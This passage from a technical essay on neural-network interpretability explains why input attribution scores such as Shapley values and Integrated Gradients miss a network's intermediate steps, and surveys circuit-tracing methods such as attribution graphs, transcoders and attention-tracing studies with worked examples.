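These methods are better than single scores for showing which inputs matter together, but they are harder to use. With 100 inputs, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. SPEX and ProxySPEX shorten the list to the largest coefficients, but Butler and colleagues admit that interactions are harder to understand than single scores. Users who want to convert the coefficients into more familiar scores also have to choose an index, and the example of the 11 workers shows how much that choice can matter.

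The score depends just as much on how absence is defined. For 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the double difference is 2 with a baseline of (0, 0). With the data from the earlier example, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the interventional value function gives 5 − 4 − 2.5 + 2.5 = 1, and the conditional one gives 5 − 5 − 5 + 2.5 = −2.5. The conditional score is negative because each input's value determines the other's, even though the two inputs reinforce each other in the model. Dhamdhere and colleagues suspected that correlation also explained their results for a model of house prices, in which the features in most of the influential pairs partly duplicated each other.

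A similar problem arises with text. In the faithfulness tests for SPEX and ProxySPEX, a placeholder replaced about half the words, producing texts that no user would write. An interaction that predicts the output well across such texts may have little effect when someone changes two words of a normal review.

Butler and colleagues present ProxySPEX as a way to answer the question "what combinations of inputs matter?" They describe answering it as a precursor and complement to research on how the model computes its output from those inputs. Their description fits every index that uses only v(S), because such an index cannot distinguish networks that reach the same outputs by different steps.

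## Why do input scores leave out the network's intermediate steps?

Two small networks show how scores can miss the steps of a calculation. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1 if a film review contains the words "not", "very" and "good", and 0 otherwise. Here are two ways to build an AND of the three inputs, as a crude detector for "not very good":

Network A: h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), output = ReLU(h + x₃ − 1)

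Network B: h = ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1), output = ReLU(x₁ + h − 1)

The hidden unit h detects "not very" in network A and "very good" in network B. For inputs between 0 and 1, however, both networks compute

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

In network A, if h is above 0, substituting its formula into the output gives the expression above. If h is 0, then x₁ + x₂ is at most 1. The output is then ReLU(x₃ − 1), which is 0 because x₃ is at most 1. That expression is also 0, because x₁ + x₂ and x₃ are each at most 1. The argument for network B is the same with x₁ and x₃ swapped.

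At (1, 1, 1), the gradient is (1, 1, 1) in both networks. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give each input ⅓ in both networks. The Möbius transform has the same single nonzero term in both, so scores for groups of inputs can't distinguish the networks either.

A researcher can tell them apart by intervening inside the network. The last two columns of the table give the output when the researcher sets h to 1 and lets the rest of the network run as usual.

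| Words present | h in A | h in B | Normal output of both | A with h set to 1 | B with h set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| not, very | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| very, good | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| not, good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For a review with "very" and "good" but no "not", setting h to 1 makes network A respond as if the review contained "not very", so its output changes from 0 to 1. In network B, h is already 1 because "very good" is present, so the output stays the same.

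The inventors of Integrated Gradients wanted scores to ignore such differences, and had already argued for implementation invariance in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016). Janizek and colleagues apply this axiom to interactions too. They object to Tsang and colleagues' interaction method because it uses the first layer's weights, which can differ greatly between networks that compute the same function. The first layer joins x₁ with x₂ in network A and x₂ with x₃ in network B, so the axiom rules out using the information that distinguishes them.

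### Methods that depend on the layers

DeepLIFT and some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) violate implementation invariance, so one might expect them to show the intermediate steps. At (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (¼, ¼, ½) for network A and (½, ¼, ¼) for network B. In each network, the input that skips the hidden unit gets the largest score.

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients give x₁ different scores because they average slopes differently. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, network A's hidden unit is on for the second half and its output unit for the last third. The output depends on x₁ only while both are on, so Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of ⅓. DeepLIFT computes an average slope of ½ for each unit separately and multiplies the two, which gives ¼. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards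 better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the chain rule does not generally hold for average slopes.

A user still can't infer the network from these scores. The function ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ + ½x₃ has no hidden units, yet DeepLIFT gives it the same scores as network A. LRP's scores match DeepLIFT's here if its rule gives the constants no share of the relevance. Otherwise, LRP's scores are (1, 1, 1) for both networks.

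LRP and DeepLIFT do score intermediate neurons, and *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) notes that methods of this kind produce these scores "for free". In network A, DeepLIFT gives h a score of ½ before dividing it between x₁ and x₂. Keeping that score and recording which inputs share it would show part of how the network combines the words, but the usual heatmap shows only each input's total score.

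### A sum over paths

The chain rule explains why the totals contain so little about the steps. A path runs from an input through one unit in each layer to the output. Its contribution to the gradient is the product of the weights along it and the slopes of the units it passes through. The derivative for an input adds up these products:

∂y/∂xᵢ = Σ over paths (product of weights × product of slopes)

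Ancona and colleagues show that LRP's basic rule and DeepLIFT use the same sum with different slopes. In place of each unit's slope, LRP uses the unit's output divided by its total input, and DeepLIFT uses the unit's average slope. LRP then multiplies the sum by the network's input, while DeepLIFT multiplies it by the difference between that input and the baseline.

In a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units each, the sum for each input has 10²⁰ terms, one for every path from that input to the output. The input gets a single number for all of them.

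Paths through a network can also cancel each other. Suppose an input x feeds two hidden units, u = ReLU(x) and w = ReLU(x), and the output is 2u − 2w. For positive x, one path contributes 2 to the gradient and the other −2, so the gradient is 0, as it would be for an input with no connection to the output. But if a researcher holds w at 0, the output rises by 2 for every unit increase in x. No method that uses only the input-output function can detect these two paths, because the output is 0 for every x.

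Near-cancellation occurs in language models, although perfect cancellation is artificial. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied a fast gradient-based way to estimate the effect of replacing the activation of one internal component, such as a neuron, with its value on another prompt. A component can affect the output directly and indirectly, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of +1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value, and the component looks unimportant.

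Their remedy blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, which disrupts the cancellation, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. It greatly improved the ranking of some neurons that the original estimate had missed. The direct effect was about 5 times the total effect for one of the three neurons they highlight, and about 12 times for another. These scores are for components, not inputs, but an input's gradient is also a sum over paths.

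A path also disappears from the gradient if it passes through a ReLU that is off, because the slope there is 0. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, give the example of a unit that estimates the risk of a heart attack:

ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂)

Here x₁ stands for chest pain and x₂ for pain that gets worse with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. When both are 1, the total is −0.1 and the output is 0. The gradient and the Integrated Gradients scores are both (0, 0), because the unit stays off along the whole path from the baseline to this input. But without x₂, the output would be 0.9. Shapley values do better in this case, giving (0.45, −0.45), because they include a run with chest pain alone.

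Dejl and colleagues estimate that conflicts of this kind involve 49% of neurons in ordinary fully connected networks and 30% in a type of transformer for tabular data. They counted inactive neurons with nonzero inputs. As described, that count would include neurons whose inputs all push them down and so don't conflict, which means the percentages may be too high.

Their own method, CAFE, gives each input separate positive and negative scores so that opposing effects don't vanish. At its most sensitive setting, it gives chest pain +0.9 and the breathing symptom −0.9. On real data, a middle setting worked better. For fully connected networks, it predicted the effects of changing inputs at least as well as other fast methods on all seven datasets. A user of CAFE can see that two inputs oppose each other, but in a larger network would still not know at which step the network combines them.

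### Scoring "floppy ear" instead of pixels

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) proposes stopping at a hidden layer instead of tracing scores all the way back to the input. It objects to saliency maps for two reasons. The first is that pixels are poor units for an explanation. A pixel means little apart from its neighbours, its value changes with the brightness or contrast of the photograph, and it is far removed from an idea such as "Labrador retriever". The second is that a saliency map usually covers one class at a time and ignores the hidden layers, so it can't show a user why a region is bright.

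Researchers studied GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. Each of its hidden layers is like a cube of numbers, with two dimensions for the position in the image and a third for the detector, or channel. To show what each detector responds to, they generated a picture that activates it strongly. Many of the pictures looked like familiar things, such as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur. They then estimated each neuron's effect on a class by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the class score. This lets a user ask how much the floppy-ear detector contributed to "Labrador retriever", instead of how much a brown pixel did.

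The method also works between hidden layers. In the interactive diagrams, a user can pick a detector and see which earlier detectors contributed to it and which later ones it supports. This would distinguish network A from network B, because h gets its contributions from x₁ and x₂ in one and from x₂ and x₃ in the other.

A layer of GoogLeNet has tens of thousands of neurons, too many for anyone to read, so the diagrams have to add some of their contributions together. Adding up all the detectors at one position shows where the evidence was but not what the network detected there. Adding up one detector over all positions keeps what was detected but loses the location. The researchers call both kinds of sum "extremely lossy". Suppose an ear detector contributes +3 at a dog's head and −1 at its back, while a fur detector contributes −1 at the head and +3 at the back. The total for each detector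 and each position is +2, the same as if every contribution had been +1.

As a compromise, they used matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table with a few patterns, to find groups of neurons that were active together. This reduced a layer to a handful of groups, but the groups had to be recomputed for each photograph.

Scores for steps inside the network have some of the same problems. A score that links a detector to the final class still adds up every path through the layers between them. Even across a single step, a score can miss an interaction, because an AND can have the same gradient as a sum. The scores for h in network A show that x₁ and x₂ feed into h, but not that both are required to activate it.

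Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues wondered whether attribution might be fundamentally flawed, since the output can depend on nonlinear interactions. They trusted it most between adjacent layers, where the relationship is nearly linear, and found scores for high-level features more consistent than scores for inputs. They also warned that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a label such as "floppy ear" can mislead.

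### The right facts and the wrong answer

A language model's inputs are tokens. Two studies from autumn 2026 show how much more researchers can learn from token scores by breaking them down across the model's computation, and what the scores still leave out.

In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) studied a model that writes its answer by filling in masked tokens over many steps, instead of from left to right. They applied Integrated Gradients to the activations of a chosen hidden layer at a chosen step, with a masked prompt as the baseline. They then summed the results at each token's position to get one score per token for every layer and step.

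One of their tests used questions about invented categories. Each prompt contains facts such as "every jelpus is a tumpus", a statement placing Rex in one category, and a question about whether Rex is a rompus or a lempus. Two to five of the facts form a chain to the right answer, and others are distractions. The researchers scored each token by how much more it supported the right option than the wrong one. They then measured how far the correct chain's share of the positive support exceeded the share expected by chance.

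| Answer | Questions | Support on the correct chain, above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Right option | 286 | +0.150 |
| Wrong option | 69 | +0.138 |

The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.53). Random chains of the same size averaged −0.020 in the comparison for right answers, so the scores did locate relevant facts. But a user could almost never have told a right answer from a wrong one by looking at where the scores fell.

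Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the errors come from how the model uses the facts, not from which parts of the input it draws on. Their results are consistent with that, but don't show what goes wrong. With only 69 wrong answers, the study could also have missed a modest difference. The researchers left out another 145 questions, on which the model named the wrong subject or a category outside the two options, and tested only one small model, with 355 million weights. They describe their scores as hypotheses that interventions should confirm, not as the circuit that produces the answer.

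The other study, *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), follows paths more directly. It examined models that are given an image and write out reasoning before they answer. Part of the image may affect the answer mainly through words in that reasoning. In one example, the important evidence was an officer's cap, which influenced the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge".

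Their method, VTRACE, estimates how much each token contributes directly to each later token, using the model's attention, and puts the results in a matrix W. Multiplying W by itself gives the contributions that pass through exactly one token in between, W³ gives those that pass through two, and so on. The method adds them all up:

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + …

The constant γ sets the weight given to longer paths. Suppose γ = 1 and an image patch contributes 0.05 to the answer directly, 0.5 to "badge" and 0.4 to "wearing". If "badge" contributes 0.4 to the answer and "wearing" contributes 0.5, each indirect path contributes 0.2 and the total is 0.45, nine times the direct contribution.

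In the officer example, the patch with the cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct contribution, 51st by its strongest path and 2nd by all paths together. Indirect paths also mattered in a test across six benchmarks, in which the researchers restored hidden tokens in order of their scores and measured how quickly the model's original response became likely again. VTRACE scored 0.610 with the indirect paths and 0.470 without them (higher is better).

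This is good evidence that direct scores miss much of what the model relies on. But VTRACE keeps only positive contributions, so it can't show one path working against another. Its final ranking also gives each token a single score, so the cap's score doesn't show which words its influence passed through. A researcher can recover some of those words from the matrix, and Yuan and colleagues draw such paths in their case studies. These paths connect tokens but don't identify the internal features that carried the information between them.

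Their results for wrong answers resemble those of Aswal and Hudelot. VTRACE's rankings were about as faithful when the model's answer was wrong (0.640) as when it was right (0.626). A faithful score identifies what the model relied on, and a model can rely on the right evidence and still give the wrong answer.

### When the function is enough

Many users don't need to know the intermediate steps. A loan applicant wants to know what would change the decision, and an auditor may only want to know whether the decision depends on a particular input column. For them, networks A and B are interchangeable as long as the inputs stay between 0 and 1.

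Sundararajan and colleagues give two reasons for ignoring the intermediate steps. Attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the inputs, a definition that doesn't include how the network works inside. Training can also produce different weights for the same function, depending on the random numbers it starts from, and they think a user's explanation shouldn't depend on those numbers. The two small networks support this view because the function they compute treats all three words alike. A user who learned from DeepLIFT that "good" counts twice as much as "not" would be misled about what happens when a word is removed.

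This defence of the axiom is sound for questions about inputs and outputs. It doesn't support the claim that the scores explain how the network reaches its output, and Sundararajan and colleagues don't make that claim. A developer who wants to repair a network, or monitor an internal feature while the network runs, needs to know what h detects.

The steps can also matter to someone who cares only about outputs, because nobody can test a function on every input. Suppose a developer checks the two networks on reviews that contain each word at most once, then changes the inputs from 0 or 1 to the number of times each word appears. For a review with "good" twice and neither of the other words, the input is (0, 0, 2). Network A outputs 1, a false alarm for "not very good", and network B outputs 0. For a review with only "not" twice, the input is (2, 0, 0), and network B gives the false alarm instead.

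The functions differ on these inputs, so output-based methods could detect the difference, but only if the developer thought to test these inputs. The scores from the original tests were identical, so they did not reveal it. If the developer had known how each network combines the words, they could have predicted both errors without running either network.

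## What does tracing internal features show that input scores do not?

To predict such errors in a language model, a developer would have to find out what its hidden layers detect and how one internal feature leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed at the AI company Anthropic, for tracing these steps on a single prompt. The method produces an attribution graph, in which the nodes are mainly internal features and each edge is a score for how much one feature contributed to a later one. It still relies on attribution, but applies it to many short steps instead of to the whole network at once.

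### Building an attribution graph

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process the information at each token with ordinary neurons.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLP layers. Its units are the graph's internal features. Each unit reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises imitation errors and the use of many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. The researchers label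 a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

The transcoder's output differs from the real one, so for each prompt the researchers add error nodes that supply the difference. They also freeze the attention patterns, which means they record how strongly each token attends to every other token in the real model and treat those weights as constants. They do the same with the factors that rescale the residual stream. With these corrections, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt.

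Freezing these parts makes the route from one feature to the next linear, so each edge has a simple formula:

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is the activation of s multiplied by the weight from s to t. The weight is the sum over all routes between them that don't pass through another feature. The edge is gradient × input for a single step. Because the step is linear, the edges into a feature add up to its total input. The feature is active only if that total exceeds a threshold.

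For example, suppose, using invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature gets 1.0 from a "Texas" feature (an activation of 2 times a weight of 0.5), 0.6 from a "say a capital" feature and −0.1 from an error node, for a total of 1.5. If its threshold is 1.2, "say Austin" switches off when either "Texas" or "say a capital" is removed. If its threshold is 0.4, either one is enough to keep it on. The edges are the same in both cases, so a researcher needs the threshold or an experiment to learn whether both features are necessary.

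Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The researchers estimate each node's influence on the output by adding the strengths of all the paths from it, much as VTRACE does for tokens, and remove the least influential nodes and edges. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. They then manually group features with similar roles. In one prompt, for instance, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered.

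The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test it on the real model by changing the activations of a group of features and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. Some of the agreement is automatic, because the direct effect of one feature on the next depends on the same weights that define the edge between them. The informative results are the effects several steps later and on the output.

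### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have identified the state first and then its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

Scores for the words in the prompt could not settle this. The following probabilities of "Austin" are invented to illustrate why.

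| Words present | Probability of "Austin" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "Dallas" | 0.1 |
| "capital" | 0 |
| "Dallas" and "capital" | 0.9 |

The Shapley values are 0.5 for "Dallas" and 0.4 for "capital", and the double difference is 0.8. These scores show that both words matter and act jointly. But "Texas" is not in the prompt, so it can't receive a score. A model that had memorised the answer could produce the same four probabilities, just as two different networks could compute the same function for "not very good".

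In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that promote the name of a capital. The "Texas" features and the features that promote a capital's name both activate "say Austin" features. The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning and a shortcut operate in parallel.

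The researchers tested this by inhibiting groups of features in the real model. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and hardly affected "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues changed the intermediate step. They took the "California" features from a version of the prompt about Oakland, then inhibited "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so an association between "Dallas" and "Austin" can't explain the new answer. The later part of the network must be able to take a state as input and produce that state's capital.

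The swap doesn't measure how much the shortcut contributes to the normal answer. The interventions were also stronger than anything in ordinary use. Setting activations to zero was often not enough to change the output, so the researchers had to set them to negative multiples of their original values. Ameisen and colleagues suspect such large changes were needed because the features capture only part of each mechanism. Some swaps involving places other than US states needed even larger changes.

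### Adding 36 and 59

Some tasks, such as arithmetic, require intermediate features. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". One path estimates the approximate size of the sum, while another works out the last digit, using a feature that detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Together they produce 95. An attribution score for each number would show that the model used both, but would not separate the two calculations.

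A single feature can't detect a particular sum directly from the two numbers. Its total input adds a contribution from the first number and one from the second, which leads to this identity:

total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

If a feature only adds a score for each input number and activates when the total exceeds a threshold, it can't detect just the sums that equal 5. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because those two pairs use the same four scores. The network needs an intermediate step, which features such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" provide.

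When the researchers inhibited the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98. The path for the approximate size remained mostly intact, which supports the idea that the two paths are separate. The experiment gives weaker support to any exact account of the digits. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but if the model were adding the remaining digit to itself, inhibiting the 9 should have given 92, and the model answered 91.

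### Why the model looked at "Sally"

The method did much worse on the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph contained strong direct edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output. These edges show that the model attended to "Sally" and copied it, but not why it attended to that word rather than to "visiting" or "sad".

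The graph can't show this because the method freezes attention. How strongly the last word attends to "Sally" becomes a constant in the edge weight, and the graph omits whatever determined it. Like an input score, each edge is a single number that doesn't show how several things combined. In one respect, the graph is less informative than a Shapley value. Removing the first "Aunt" and rerunning the model would change the attention patterns, so a Shapley value for that word would include their effect.

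In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention. Each attention head computes a query from the current token and a key from each token it could attend to, and multiplies them to get an attention score:

score = xᵀWy

Here x is the residual stream at the current token, y is the residual stream at the other token, and W contains the head's query and key weights. The formula is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in x when y stays fixed and linear in y when x stays fixed. The researchers write x and y as sums of internal features and multiply out:

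score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀWvⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

An attention score can be written as a sum of terms, one for each pair of a feature at the current token and a feature at the other token. Each term is the product of the two features' activations and a weight that depends on their directions. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the weight is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score, and setting either activation to zero removes all of it. Kamath and colleagues assign each contribution to the pair instead of dividing it between the two features, and list the pairs by the size of their contributions.

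The researchers also needed to know which attention heads carry each edge. Information can pass between distant layers through an enormous number of sequences of heads. To avoid this, they replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders, networks that express the residual stream at every layer as a sum of a few active features. Each edge then crosses only one layer, so they could calculate every head's share of it. However, edges through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may apply only to the prompt being studied.

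For "Aunt Sally", the new graph shows two stages. First, at the word "Sally", some heads attend to a title that precedes a name, in this case "Aunt", which lets the model mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally" and copy it.

Kamath and colleagues tested the second stage on the heads that contributed most to the edge, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. They removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only where these heads calculated their attention scores. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they got the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

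### Checking an answer without computing it

The extended graphs also revealed how Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" for red. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to first work out that bananas are yellow and then compare the two colours, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, one set of attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they did not.

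When the researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the heads that detect matches attended less to "banana", the heads that detect mismatches attended more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. Input scores could show that "banana" and "yellow" interact, but not which of the two procedures the model follows.

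The extended method still leaves part of attention unexplained. The softmax function divides a fixed amount of attention among tokens, so a token can receive attention because the alternatives scored poorly. A researcher has to look for such cases by hand. Kamath and colleagues also did not study the effect of word positions. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, they found that heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the option 1945. But they could not fully trace how the model had produced that feature, because part of the computation was in error nodes.

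In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) use a different method that doesn't require training a set of features. They compare keys that match a query in some respect with keys that don't. For example, if a prompt asks for the fruit in a list, "apple" matches but "dog" doesn't. They average the products of queries and keys for each group, then subtract one average from the other to isolate the part of the interaction that depends on the match.

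In heads of Llama 3.1 8B that select items by category, each of five categories occupied a single direction. When the researchers exchanged the components along these directions between a fruit and an animal, much of the attention moved from one to the other, far more than when they exchanged random components. Some attention did not move, so other features must also have contributed. For prompts that place items in labelled boxes, the researchers split each attention score into a part for the order of the items, a part for their identity and an unexplained remainder. The main drawback is that researchers must know in advance which kind of match to look for.

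Tracing is also harder when many attention heads contribute to an edge. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces their number by training GPT-2 further so that each token attends to fewer others. On average, accounting for 90% of an edge then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", it took five heads instead of more than forty. These results describe the retrained model, though, and a developer may need to explain the original.

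### How much of the computation a graph covers

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their case studies come from these successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does on each prompt. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs, reports that several groups have rebuilt the method for open models and reproduced many of the findings. These replications make it less likely that the results depend on one company's software, but they don't address the limited share of prompts that the graphs can explain.

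The transcoder also falls well short of replacing the model. In a test on an 18-layer research model, without error nodes or frozen attention, the most likely next token with the largest transcoder matched the original model's about half the time. The test excluded predictions the original model got wrong or made with at least 80% confidence, so it left out many easy words. When the replacement is corrected for a specific prompt, its output matches the original's exactly on that prompt, but only because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoder misses.

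Two scores measure how much the error nodes contribute. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to important nodes comes from tokens and features. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a new kind of transcoder scored 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness, compared with 0.577 and 0.894 for a version that handles each layer separately. Even with the better transcoder, about 38% of the influence came from error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

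In some prompts, the errors hide almost all of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software written with scrambled capital letters, which it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model recognised the request as harmful. An earlier type of graph had a similar problem. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the circuits that the graph's inventors interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 would mean that the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour.

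Ordinary graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature can matter because something has switched it off. In Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing about these suppressed features, which don't appear in the graph unless a researcher adds them.

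Grouping the features takes judgement. The researchers looked for a general "say 'during'" feature using twelve prompts that Haiku completes with that word, but no feature was active for all twelve. The transcoder had divided the idea into many narrower features, and larger transcoders divided it further. Researchers therefore combine features by hand, which takes time and could make a graph look tidier than the model is. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing their groups before they saw the intervention results. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method that would automate some of this grouping.

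### Whether the replacement takes the same steps

A transcoder can match the output of every layer and still compute it differently from the real model. Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the real model and measured the effects on other features. Over 20 prompts, these effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. They also made the same changes in the replacement model and the real model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains in a graph are less trustworthy than short ones.

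A cross-layer transcoder can hide interactions between features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder that handles each layer separately gives a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version merges them into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it leaves out how "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthen each other over several layers, which the separate version shows.

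*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested a cross-layer transcoder on a small logical network whose steps were already known. The transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour, but it sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, so it did not show the steps the network actually used. The penalty on active features can encourage this, because one early feature that writes to several later layers may incur a smaller penalty than a chain of features.

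A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes an even simpler case. A network can compute the absolute value of x with two units, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder can match the network's outputs on the training data by a different mechanism, such as a feature that recognises a frequently repeated input and writes the memorised answer. Predictions based on that feature would fail once someone changed the input.

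These results cast more doubt on the direct route in the Dallas graph than on the route through "Texas". A transcoder that skips steps could produce a false shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", but it would be less likely to add a "Texas" step that the model doesn't have. The switch to "Sacramento", which happened in the real model, is further evidence for the "Texas" step.

### Tracing the original network

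Researchers could try to avoid the replacement's problems by tracing the original neurons instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work dismissed neurons too quickly because it measured an MLP layer's outputs, which are mixtures of its neurons' activations, rather than the activations themselves. Circuits made of activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of outputs.

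They also replaced Integrated Gradients with RelP, a scoring method related to layer-wise relevance propagation. RelP needs only one backward pass, during which it treats each nonlinear part of the network as a constant factor. In a test of whether Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb when the researchers replaced all other neurons' activations with their averages. These neurons performed about as well as circuits made of trained features, without any error nodes.

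Arora and colleagues then wrote 50 questions about state capitals in the style of the Dallas prompt. For the Dallas question, their method selected 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". These matched the groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. Changing the activations of any group except "state" altered the model's top answer. Suppressing "Texas", for example, led the model to name capitals of other states.

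The agreement between two models and two kinds of units is good evidence for the "Texas" step. It is weaker evidence that the two circuits match in detail, because the researchers already knew the six categories and hand-picked fewer than a tenth of the neurons.

A less selective test covered all 50 questions. The researchers took the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group and multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2. For most questions, changing this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The questions didn't name the state, so this result fits the idea that the model identifies the state as a step toward naming the capital. However, RelP freezes attention, so these circuits don't explain why a head attends to a particular word.

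In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) include attention without training a replacement. Their method, UNPACK, starts from the output and passes credit back through the original model. At each attention head, it traces both the information the head copied and the queries and keys that determined where the head attended. UNPACK produces a list of paths with positive or negative scores, from which the researchers can also calculate a total for each token.

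The UNPACK tests used sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where GPT-2 should answer "Alice". Following all three routes gave "Alice" the highest score of any token in 97 of 100 prompts, compared with 21 when the method followed only the keys. When "Bob" was considered as a possible answer, the first "Bob" in the sentence scored 22.2 and the second only 7.3, although they are the same word. In similar sentences with three different names, a name in the second position scored 23.9.

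Earlier research on GPT-2 explains the difference. The second "Bob" makes the model more likely to predict "Bob" through copying, but it also triggers heads that detect the repetition and suppress the name. The score of 7.3 combines these opposing effects, so by itself it would suggest only that the second "Bob" matters little. But in one prompt, the strongest path ran from the second mention through the first MLP layer to a head that suppresses the repeated name. UNPACK also recovered the three known connections between groups of heads, with the expected heads among the top candidates in at least 95% of traces.

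Chen and colleagues tested only this task, where the circuit was already known, and they had to know which type of connection to look for. UNPACK's paths also connect heads and layers rather than features with meanings such as "Texas", so a user would learn the route the information took but would have to find out separately what each part detects.

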